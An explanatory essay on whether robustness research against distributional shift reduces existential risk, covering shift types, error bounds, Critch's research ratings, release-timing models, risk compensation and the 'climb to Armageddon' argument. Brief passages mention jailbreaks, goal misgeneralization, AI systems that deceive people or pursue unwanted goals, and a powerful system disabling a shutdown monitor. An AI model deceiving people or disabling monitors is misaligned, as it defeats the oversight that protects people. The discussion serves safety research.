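# Does research on robustness to distributional shift reduce existential risk?

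## What distributional shift is, and how research against existential risk is judged

Distributional shift is a difference between the situations developers trained or tested a machine-learning system on and those it encounters in use. It occurs, for example, when a network that learned to find pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays is used at another hospital. Systems often perform worse after such a shift, and a large research field tries to prevent this. People who want to reduce existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad) disagree about whether the field deserves their effort. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated it one out of ten for helpfulness and expected companies to pay for it anyway. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argued that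 existing incentives make systems only partly robust and do not cover rare, extreme events. They wrote for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk. In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author presented many of the same research areas as ways to reduce that risk.

### Expected loss in training and in use

Supervised learning starts from examples, each an input x (an image, say) with a label y (the animal in it). Let P be the probability distribution that the training examples come from, and Q the distribution that the system faces in deployment. Both cover inputs and labels together. Distributional shift means that P ≠ Q, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, uses the same definition for them. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong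 one. The expected loss of a model f under P is

L(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

and L(f, Q) is the same average for examples drawn from Q. With the 0-or-1 loss, both are error rates.

Developers never see all of P. They adjust the model until its average loss on a finite sample is low, then check it on held-out examples from the same source. With enough held-out examples, the average loss on them is close to L(f, P). This procedure doesn't involve Q at all. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same, but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. A previously perfect model would get every picture wrong, and no inspection of the pictures could reveal the change. Without some assumption about how P and Q are related, no method can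 guarantee anything about a model's performance on Q.

Theorists therefore prove bounds that contain the distance between the two distributions. For a loss between 0 and 1, the simplest is

L(f, Q) ≤ L(f, P) + d(P, Q),

where d(P, Q), the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. When the distance is large, a low loss under P guarantees very little.

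In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a classifier to tell sheep from goats, which are equally common in the data. Most of the sheep stand on pasture and most of the goats on rock, so the background matches the label in 95% of the training images. The shape the classifier detects matches the label in 90%. On the customer's farm, most of the sheep stand on rock and most of the goats on pasture, so the background matches the label in only 20% of images, while the detected shape still matches in 90%.

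Training selects a rule based on the background, because its error is 5%, against 10% for a rule based on shape. If the two features' errors are independent, combining them does not help. The background is right and the shape wrong in 9.5% of training images, and the reverse holds in 4.5%, so the rule with the lowest error follows the background whenever the two conflict. On the farm, the background rule's accuracy falls from 95% to 20%. The distance between P and Q is 0.75, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80, which is exactly the background rule's error there. The shape rule's error stays at 0.10 under the same shift. A model's accuracy after a shift therefore depends on which patterns it relies on, and these can't be determined from its training score.

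The case would be worse if every sheep in the training set had stood on pasture and every goat on rock. P would then give zero probability to a sheep on rock, and a rule that labels it a goat would fit the data as well as one that labels it a sheep. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, showed that this gap also undermines earlier error bounds. Those bounds compare the training and deployment labels for the same input, but the training label is arbitrary for any input that training doesn't cover. Chen and Xia instead compare each deployment input mainly with nearby training inputs, which gives a quantity that can be estimated from data. Their guarantee still weakens as the distance between deployment and training inputs grows.

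Real networks behave less starkly than the invented classifier. Researchers have long tested them on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), backgrounds matched the kind of bird in 90% of training images, and the test images reversed the relationship. Ordinary training reached 66% accuracy on the test, compared with 50% for guessing and 90% for a model trained on balanced backgrounds. A network that looked only at backgrounds would have scored about 10%, so this one had evidently learned to use both the bird and the background. A training method that corrects for the background raised accuracy to 83%. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses 287 hand-made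 masks to train a detector that separates bird from background. The masks show which part of the picture is supposed to matter, information that the labels don't include.

Outside the laboratory, the misleading feature is usually harder to see. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected blood from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but it would have been useless in a clinic. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut cites the pneumonia networks, which did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new X-rays from their own. Plaut also cites a collision that investigators attributed partly to a self-driving car's inability to identify a pedestrian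 crossing away from a crosswalk.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers usually classify distributional shifts by which factor of the joint distribution changes, using either p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) or p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y).

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian", but the contrast and brightness are unlike anything in the training images.

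Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. The standard example is disease and symptoms, because a disease causes the same symptoms however many people have it. But the correct prediction from a symptom still depends on how common the disease is. In an invented example, 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a cough. If 1% of the population is ill, about 7% of people with a cough have the disease. If an outbreak raises the share of ill people to 20%, about 67% of people with a cough have it.

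Concept shift means that the correct label for the same input changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good, so a language model that once classified reviews containing the word correctly now labels praise as criticism.

Whether a shift is covariate or conceptual can depend on what counts as the input. If the sheep-and-goat classifier receives the whole image, the farm presents a covariate shift, because a picture of a sheep on rock shows a sheep both in training and on the farm. If it receives only two readings, "rock" and "sheep-shaped", the shift is conceptual, because that pair more often than not meant a goat in training but nearly always means a sheep on the farm.

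Different kinds of shift call for different repairs. For covariate shift, developers can weight each training example by how much more probable it is under Q than under P. In the invented example, an image with a misleading background would count 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times and an image with a matching one about 0.2 times. The weighted error of the background rule rises to 80%, so training selects the shape rule instead. The method needs inputs from the deployment setting, but not their labels, and it fails where training had no examples, because the weight would be infinite. For label shift, developers can estimate the new label proportions from a reasonably accurate classifier's predictions and its known pattern of mistakes. After an abrupt concept shift, developers can do little except collect new labels and train again.

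All three repairs require information about the new setting, and language models are continually used in new settings. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real prompts sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 by date, kind of user and region. They fine-tuned small open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on one group of prompts, tested them on another, and compared their answers with those of models fine-tuned on data that matched the test. The mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was between kinds of user. Another AI model judged the comparisons, and an answer could lose without being wrong. The experiment measures how much matching data helps small specialized models, and its results apply only loosely to much larger general ones.

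Deploying a model can also cause the shift. In another of Dive into Deep Learning's examples, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts basing loan decisions on footwear. Applicants notice and all buy Oxfords, so footwear no longer predicts repayment, though no one has become more creditworthy. Q here depends on f, so no dataset from before the launch could have represented it.

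### Three research aims

Under the common heading of robustness, researchers pursue three aims, and success at one does not bring success at the others.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness means continuing to behave acceptably under distributional shift. In the example, the model should learn shape. Research toward this aim tries new training methods, more varied data and harder test sets. It has a limit in principle, which Plaut illustrates with a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients. If a vase is later in the way, the training data don't show whether breaking it would be bad, good or neutral. Adding vases to the data solves the problem for vases, but the robot will still meet other objects that nobody thought to include. In some failures of this kind, the system remains fully competent at something its designers did not want, which is known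 as goal misgeneralization.

OOD detection requires less of a system, which only has to recognize that an input or a situation is unlike its training data. It can then stop, take a safe fallback action or ask a person about the vase. Plaut builds a research program on this approach, reasoning that shifts are inevitable and that constant human supervision of every system is impractical. But a detector is useless if it misses hazards, and operators learn to ignore it if it raises too many false alarms. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues noted that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably flag random noise as anomalous.

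The invented classifier shows that a shift can be too subtle to detect from a single image. A sheep on rock is not alarming by itself, because 5% of the training images had mismatched backgrounds. The shift is detectable from how often shape and background conflict. They pointed to different animals in 14% of training images and do so in 74% of images on the farm, so a monitor would find about 15 conflicts in 20 new pictures, compared with the expected 3 or so. It can count these conflicts without labels, but only if it is set up to compare those two features.

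Adversarial robustness means behaving acceptably on inputs that someone or something has chosen in order to cause failure. One can write it as a distributional shift in which an opponent picks Q. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe a family of training methods that minimize the worst loss over a whole set of distributions. Applied to expected loss, the quantity to keep low is

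max L(f, Q), over all Q in the set 𝒬.

A rule's worst-case accuracy depends on the set of distributions an opponent can choose from. An opponent who controls only the backgrounds can reduce the background rule's accuracy to zero but cannot affect the shape rule. An opponent who can also select the animals can make the shape rule fail every time, despite its 90% average accuracy, by choosing only the 10% whose shape misleads.

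Much of the research up to 2021 assumed that attackers make tiny changes to an image. Hendrycks and colleagues considered this too narrow, since someone who wants to get a copied picture past a filter can rotate it. Plaut also counts jailbreaks as adversarial shifts. Jailbreaks are prompts that users devise to make a language model answer requests it learned to refuse.

Plaut excludes three kinds of AI failure from these headings: privacy problems, faults that already occurred in training but that developers missed or tolerated, and harm from interactions between agents that each behave safely alone.

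### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks*. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) later defined it as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a good future. So extinction is one case among several. Humanity might also survive without ever reaching or regaining an advanced civilization, reach one that is irreparably bad, or reach a good one and then ruin it.

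Such risks are singled out because of what would be lost afterwards. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He saw it between the two wars, because only the war that kills everybody removes all later generations. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives of normal length are still to come. Lowering the probability of losing them by one millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 10^8 lives in expectation.

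The arithmetic assumes that lives that would otherwise never begin count as much as present ones. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that several positions in population ethics reject this, and that on some of them early extinction might not be very bad. Greaves also considers extinction alone too narrow a definition of existential catastrophe, since a permanent worldwide tyranny might be comparably terrible. For those who think early extinction would be enormously bad, Greaves suggests defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as that or worse. Critch similarly uses "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction.

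AI safety is much broader than existential safety. Research that helps a car recognize pedestrians away from crosswalks saves lives and is safety research by any ordinary standard. It contributes to existential safety only if it also lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe, for example because the same technique keeps a far more powerful system under control.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

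People who choose between causes on these grounds commonly use a test with three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at the project that later became Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and Owen Cotton-Barratt devised a quantitative version in 2014, which the careers organization 80,000 Hours adopted. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives the three definitions:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
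- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

When the terms are multiplied together, the percentages cancel and leave the good that one extra person or dollar does. Neglectedness in this sense is calculated from a field's size. One more researcher enlarges a field of 100 people by 1% and a field of 10,000 by 0.01%. Other authors use the word more loosely. Critch, for instance, scores neglect by what he calls subjective judgment.

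Other things equal, work on a neglected problem achieves more, because people tend to take the best opportunities first and leave less valuable ones for later contributors. Cotton-Barratt argues that the returns to a research field grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources in it. One piece of evidence is that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed about level while research spending grew exponentially. If benefit equals k log R, where R is the number of researchers and k measures how much the field's results matter, then one more researcher adds about k / R.

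This is why the value of a field can differ so much from the value of joining it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that robustness research has 5,000 people and k = 10, and that a smaller safety field has 50 people and k = 1. Counting from the first researcher, the larger field has produced about 22 times as much good as the smaller one, but an additional researcher does ten times as much good in the smaller field. So someone could, without contradiction, accept that robustness research is indispensable and advise against going into it.

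Cotton-Barratt adds that if one person leaves research undone today, somebody else will probably do it later. A contribution's value is therefore the value of making progress earlier, which is usually less than the value of the result itself. The logarithmic rule is least reliable at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that a problem's neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons, and suggests asking whether markets or governments will solve the problem without help. Companies that make their products robust in order to sell them contribute what 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort. 80,000 Hours usually leaves this effort out of its neglectedness scores and accounts for it under tractability instead, reasoning that a new researcher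 will find many of the promising approaches already tried. This adjustment is hard to make because it requires knowing how much of the commercial work is relevant to the failures one cares about.

The answer also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and "robustness" is very broad, covering misread road signs, outdated spam filters and AI agents that act without supervision. 80,000 Hours insists that importance and neglectedness be assessed for the same problem. An estimate mixes two problems if it bases importance on preventing an AI catastrophe but measures neglectedness by counting everyone who improves image classifiers.

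## Does robustness research make AI safer or only bring it into use sooner?

In a November 2020 post, Critch compared ten areas of AI research by how much they might reduce existential risk. He scored each on helpfulness, educational value and neglect, and described the scores as entirely subjective.

An area's helpfulness to existential safety depends on whether the services it will probably make possible would make an existential catastrophe less likely. This rating accounts for everyone who might use the results, so an area scores lower if companies are likely to apply them dangerously. Educational value is how much more effective a researcher who cares about existential safety would become by studying or working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress in the area falls short of what Critch thinks it needs, so a fashionable area can still be neglected.

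| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD robustness | 1/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 8/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

Preference learning trains AI systems to act on what people want. Agent foundations is the theory of what agents are and how they make decisions. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Critch expected interpretability to be only slightly more neglected than OOD robustness by 2030, yet rated it eight times as helpful. He thought it would let developers judge their systems more accurately and let others hold those developers to account. It might also help rival institutions and countries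 cooperate over the systems they run.

These scores rest on Critch's view that externalities are the most likely source of existential risk, which he explained in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). By externalities he meant harm to humanity as a whole from many AI systems and organizations competing with one another, which no single company has a commercial reason to prevent. He therefore thinks technical research helps mainly by preparing for what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have certain effects on society or to avoid them. A company can easily dismiss a demand as impossible if meeting it would take ten more years of research, but less easily if researchers have already published a solution.

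The argument against working on OOD robustness is that companies need robust systems to sell AI products, so they will pay for the research themselves. They release a product once it is reliable enough, so progress in robustness mostly brings the release forward. Researchers in the field also seldom think at length about the structure of society or human values, which in Critch's opinion leaves them collectively blind to the consequences of the technology they help to build. An additional researcher therefore contributes little to existential safety.

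Critch recommended learning about robustness research and did not tell anyone to fear it for speeding up AI. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, he extended the underlying point to all AI research (Critch, 2024). He wrote that no area, including alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people want), is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it.

In a comment on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano found the complaint about the field's lack of reflection plausible, but asked how it affected the value of the field's results, as opposed to the value of spending time with the people in it. A training method that keeps a model reliable in new conditions works equally well whether or not its inventor has thought about society. The complaint is more convincing as an explanation of which problems the field selects, since researchers who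 never think about institutions are unlikely to study how institutions fail. But the argument for the low helpfulness score depends mostly on the claim about release dates.

### When a company releases a system

Christiano read Critch as assuming that developers release a technology once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so research can change the release date but not how reliable the technology is at release. He thought it more plausible that developers weigh many qualities together. In his example, a developer releases a system when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches a threshold. Research that improves reliability would then make the system more reliable and slower at release than it would otherwise have been.

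Whether robustness research makes a system more reliable at release can depend on the developer's rule for releasing it. In an invented example, reliability grows by 1 point a year and speed by 2, both from zero, and the research doubles the growth of reliability. If the developer releases the system once reliability reaches 5, the research moves the release from year 5 to year 2.5, and reliability at release is still 5. If the developer instead waits until reliability and speed add up to 15, the release moves from year 5 to year 3.75, reliability at release rises from 5 to 7.5, and speed falls from 10 to 7.5.

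Critch confirmed that he was more or less assuming a fixed level of reliability at release. He thinks reliability matters so much in decisions about real-world technology that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. He also thinks slower progress in robustness would delay the release of transformative technology much more than it would improve the technology's quality or safety at release.

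"Roughly" matters here, because the fixed level is an extreme case of the weighted sum. Suppose the developer would give up w points of speed for one point of reliability, and releases when

w × reliability + speed = 5w + 10.

Without the research, this developer always releases in year 5 with a reliability of 5. With it, the developer releases in year (5w + 10) / (2w + 2), with a reliability of twice that number.

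| Weight on reliability (w) | Release with the research | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (speed alone decides) | year 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | year 3.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | year 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Reliability alone decides | year 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

Robustness research improves the released system more when the developer cares less about reliability. If a developer ignores reliability and schedules the release around other qualities, the released system gets the whole gain. A developer who gives reliability four times the weight of speed comes close to Critch's rule, though reliability still rises by a fifth.

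An earlier release leaves less time for other safety work, such as agreeing on rules for AI or finding out how models reason. In the example, the research brings release forward by 2.5 years if the developer waits only for a fixed level of reliability, and by 1.25 years if the developer weighs reliability and speed equally. Suppose each year of other work before release is worth as much to safety as v points of reliability. Without the research, reliability and other work are together worth 5 + 5v points at release. With the research, a fixed requirement reduces the total to 5 + 2.5v, which is a loss if the other work has any value. Equal weighting changes it to 7.5 + 3.75v, which is a gain only if v is below 2. So even if Christiano's rule is correct, someone who thinks a year of governance work is worth more than two points of reliability should still consider the research a net loss for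 safety.

Release records could help show which rule developers follow. Under a fixed requirement, an advance in robustness should lead to an earlier release with the same failure rate as before. If developers trade reliability against other qualities, the failure rate at release should fall too. Researchers could also compare products released at the same time. Under a fixed requirement, a fast, cheap model and a slow, expensive one should fail about equally often, whereas a developer who makes trade-offs will accept more failures from a product that is better in other ways. For either comparison, researchers would have to test each product on the same unfamiliar tasks at release. They would also have to allow for users giving harder jobs to more capable systems, since a constant failure rate on harder work is an improvement.

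Apple appeared to apply a fixed requirement when it delayed new features for its assistant Siri. Willison (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report on leaked internal meetings, which said Apple held the features back because they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. That June, Apple's software chief Craig Federighi said publicly that the work needed more time to reach the company's "high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). But a manager in the leaked account also said that competitors might have launched the same features. If companies have different requirements, the least demanding one releases first, so when a technology comes into use depends on that company's judgment.

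Google DeepMind's published safety plan is closer to Christiano's picture. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its researchers expect tradeoffs between safety and performance. For example, an agent that explains its reasoning in terms people can follow may be slower. The researchers aim to make safe designs perform better, so that choosing one means giving up less performance. But the plan describes design choices and intentions, and a company that makes such tradeoffs during development could still apply a fixed requirement at the end.

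Both rules also leave open which failures count toward reliability. Nisan, a commenter on Critch's post, did not accept the worry about faster deployment in the case of alignment research, because Nisan thought a product could pass internal review and not immediately provoke lawsuits without being aligned well enough to avoid ending the world. The same doubt applies to robustness. If a company's review covers everyday errors but not rare, extreme situations, research on those situations cannot bring the release forward, because the review doesn't measure the improvement. Even under a fixed requirement, the released product keeps the whole improvement. Critch's claim about timing is therefore strongest for the kinds of robustness that customers notice, and how much companies pay for the other kinds depends on their incentives.

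### The relative size of the risks

Christiano suspected that Critch's unusual conclusions came mostly from unusual estimates of how large various risks are. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, reached a similar view when he summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter. Shah thought Critch expected existing incentives to solve most of the problem in robustness and preference learning, and expected governance to be much harder. Shah disagreed with at least that ranking.

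Shah had earlier estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment, in which AI systems try to do things that nobody wants, if no one intervened for the sake of the long-term future. He said the risk was no higher primarily because developers already have strong incentives to avoid such failures. He and Critch might therefore agree about companies and disagree mainly about whether society's default ways of governing AI are good enough. Shah was much more optimistic that they are.

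Estimates like these can change whether robustness research looks beneficial on balance, even if the release rule stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the research removes a fifth of the risk from systems that misbehave, while the earlier release adds a fifth to the risk from poor governance. If misbehaving systems carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and poor governance 2%, the research removes 2 percentage points of risk and adds 0.4. If those estimates are swapped, it removes 0.4 and adds 2. Critch is closer to the second view. In the comments, he attributed the largest share of his probability of an existential failure to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

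Shah also argued that robustness research is useful for the purpose Critch cares about most. Governance demands are usually requests that AI systems have some loosely described property, such as fairness. To meet one, developers have to work out which behavior has the property, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does in situations they did not train it on. The last step is OOD robustness. Shah expected this approach to work within a decade for a demand that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

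Christiano had made the related point that developers can test for a property only before a system goes into use, and that OOD robustness research aims to find out whether the property will hold afterwards. He suggested that giving the field low priority makes sense if this is the easy part of the problem, or if the research makes no real progress on it. Critch valued the field's educational side for a similar reason. Shah's argument is hard to reconcile with a helpfulness score of 1 for robustness research and 6 for fairness research, since a rule about fairness does little good if systems follow it only in familiar conditions. However, his argument doesn't show that more robustness research is needed, because companies might do enough of it.

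### Developers who use extra safety to take more risk

A system can be safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this gap a dangerous valley. *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) calls it a "ditch of danger" and gives the example of a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, almost all of them among people who would get none of the money.

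The valley is a reason to be wary of partial progress, but faster research can also shorten it, an effect the release models leave out. Suppose the developer releases the system when its reliability reaches 5, society would be safe at 8, and reliability keeps growing at the same rate after release. At 1 point a year, the system is in use but not safe enough from year 5 to year 8. At 2 points a year, this period runs from year 2.5 to year 4, so it starts earlier but lasts half as long. If each year in the valley is equally dangerous, research that doubles the rate of progress halves the total risk from the valley, even though reliability at release is unchanged.

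This result depends on the developer keeping the same system. A developer who finds that a system has become safer may instead release a more powerful one and enter a new valley. Economists call this risk compensation. The standard example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, worked out when the response cancels the benefit, using a single AI developer as the example. Other people have done an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to release, C. The probability that the release causes no existential catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If the world survives, the developer gets a value of C + k, where k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. The developer's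 expected value is then

e^(−C/S) × (C + k),

which is highest at C = S − k, or at C = 0 if S is smaller than k.

If k is zero, C equals S, and the probability of survival is e^(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, more safety work can lower the probability of survival. When k = 1 and S = 1, for example, the developer releases nothing and survival is certain. Doubling S to 2 makes it worthwhile to release a system with C = 1, and the probability of survival falls to 61%. At S = 4 the developer chooses C = 3, and it falls to 47%.

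The decline ends when the developer has no use for more capability. If the highest useful level of C is 3, all further safety work reduces risk, and survival rises to 69% at S = 8 and 90% at S = 30. Trammell sees the same pattern in aviation. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, more safety work greatly reduced the chance that a flight would crash, because flying recklessly would save passengers little more than a few minutes and a small part of the fare.

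The offset is therefore large only where fear of accidents is holding people back from something they badly want. In 2024 Trammell judged that this fear was holding AI developers back very little, so safety work was unlikely to provoke much extra risk for the time being. He thought this had a good chance of changing once developers could build systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks. One commenter doubted that developers would ever show real restraint, in which case safety work would reduce risk without this offset.

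Competition between companies can produce the same offset. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a race in which companies choose between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the tool, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* that a safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer but also lets companies push performance higher to beat their rivals. This can cancel the entire safety gain. If companies already operate at the highest performance they can practically reach, they can't raise it further, so every improvement in safety reduces risk. Safety research may then do the most good when companies are careless, which matches the zero-weight row in the release table.

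Modeling Cooperation notes, as an exception, that some compensation occurs even at the limit of performance if safety research helps developers raise that limit. OOD robustness is especially likely to raise it, because a system that copes with unfamiliar conditions is more useful as well as safer. OOD detection may raise it less, since a detector that makes a system stop and ask for help protects people but slows the system down.

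The EA Forum essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that without regulation, only cautious companies will adopt safeguards that slow a system down, so reckless companies will take the lead. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The essay's main premise is that safety work takes time and money and loses companies contracts. The argument doesn't apply to a training method that makes a product both more robust and more useful, because reckless companies would have reason to use it too.

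The remedy in each of these models is to stop companies from choosing the level of risk alone. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, which would let a regulator block a release riskier than society is willing to accept. In the valley example, a regulator would require a reliability of 8. Robustness research would still bring the release forward from year 8 to year 4, but the system would be safe enough when released.

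### Whether preventing small failures leads to a worse one

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety measures could be dangerous even if they don't change release dates. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall now, when she would break only a few bones.

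Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. The authors count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. One should not do something that one expects to make things worse.

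It follows that one should not provide the safety measures. The authors don't apply this argument to sterile surgical instruments or aircraft maintenance checklists, because those measures do not obviously make the instruments or the aircraft more dangerous over time. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

Robustness research prevents many small failures while systems become more powerful, which could make the first failure more catastrophic. Suppose AI grows more powerful each year, the first failure ends AI development for good, and any failure from year 11 onward kills everyone. A safety measure that lowers the yearly chance of failure from 20% to 10% raises the chance of getting through the first ten years without a failure from 11% to 35%. If a failure is bound to happen eventually, the measure therefore more than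 triples the chance of extinction.

If development instead continues after a small failure, AI reaches the deadly level in year 11 with or without the measure, and survival from then on depends on the annual chance of failure. The probability of surviving the next five years is 33% without the measure and 59% with it. So the argument works only if small failures stop development or at least make it much safer. Unlike a climber's fall, which ends the climb by itself, an AI accident ends development only if people decide to end it.

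Cappelen and colleagues discuss an example that makes the same point. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first attack is the far worse one on the town, but saving it is obviously right. They accept this and reply that AI is less predictable. Destroying the village might lead the town to improve its defenses, and a reputation for safety might attract money to AI and bring the final disaster closer. Both effects are possible, and their size is an empirical matter. The original argument doesn't account for them because it ranks actions only by the first failure.

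The premise that a failure will occur is also open to challenge. Optimists expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. If the annual chance of failure starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that no failure ever happens is about 81%. The paper gives three reasons to doubt such progress. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable they can become. Near-perfect safety requires very precise control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if safety and danger grow together, a disaster could happen even if danger is ahead only briefly.

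These reasons suggest that the chance of failure can't be reduced below some minimum, and any constant chance above zero makes a failure certain in the long run. But at a constant 0.1% a year, the average wait is 1,000 years, and most people would count those years in favor of the measures that secured them. The authors reply to a similar point that the benefits of powerful AI are speculative and that it could make long lives horrific. They concede in a footnote that, if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be, their argument holds only until AI is powerful enough to reach it, though they doubt that such a limit exists. For someone mainly concerned with extinction, the limit is extinction itself, and once AI can cause it, postponing a failure is a clear benefit.

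Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, have since examined how humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories* analyzes four possibilities. In two of them, something prevents AI from becoming dangerously powerful. In another, which they discuss further in a reply to their critics, AI becomes extremely powerful but people align it with human values. They raise difficulties for alignment, and Svarc objects that they have not substantiated the claim that extremely powerful systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. To the extent that any of these possibilities is likely, catastrophe is uncertain, and robustness research may help humanity avoid it.

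Another response is to soften the fall, as a safety net would. The paper argues that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and equipment as prevention, and that repairing widespread damage is harder than causing it. It makes an exception for measures that do both, such as handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. Some robustness research resembles handles more than chalk. A monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and shuts a system down can prevent a failure or interrupt one that has already begun, though it would do little against a system powerful enough to disable it.

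In a LessWrong discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that the central safety measure under debate is a pause in AI development, which keeps AI weak. Another remarked that people seem to be rushing ahead even though they know of no promising alignment method. If that is right, withholding safety measures would not keep AI weak until its first failure, because developers would make it more powerful anyway. Robustness research could not make those developers much less cautious than they already are.

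## How far commercial incentives pay for robustness

Critch's case against working on OOD robustness assumes that companies will do the work anyway, because they can't sell AI products without it. His neglect scores are subjective judgments, so the assumption needs other evidence. Publication counts give some indication of what AI companies study, and the self-driving car industry shows what happens when a product is worthless unless it is robust.

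### What AI companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server for technical research that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best.

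| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller categories together | 11 | 14% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

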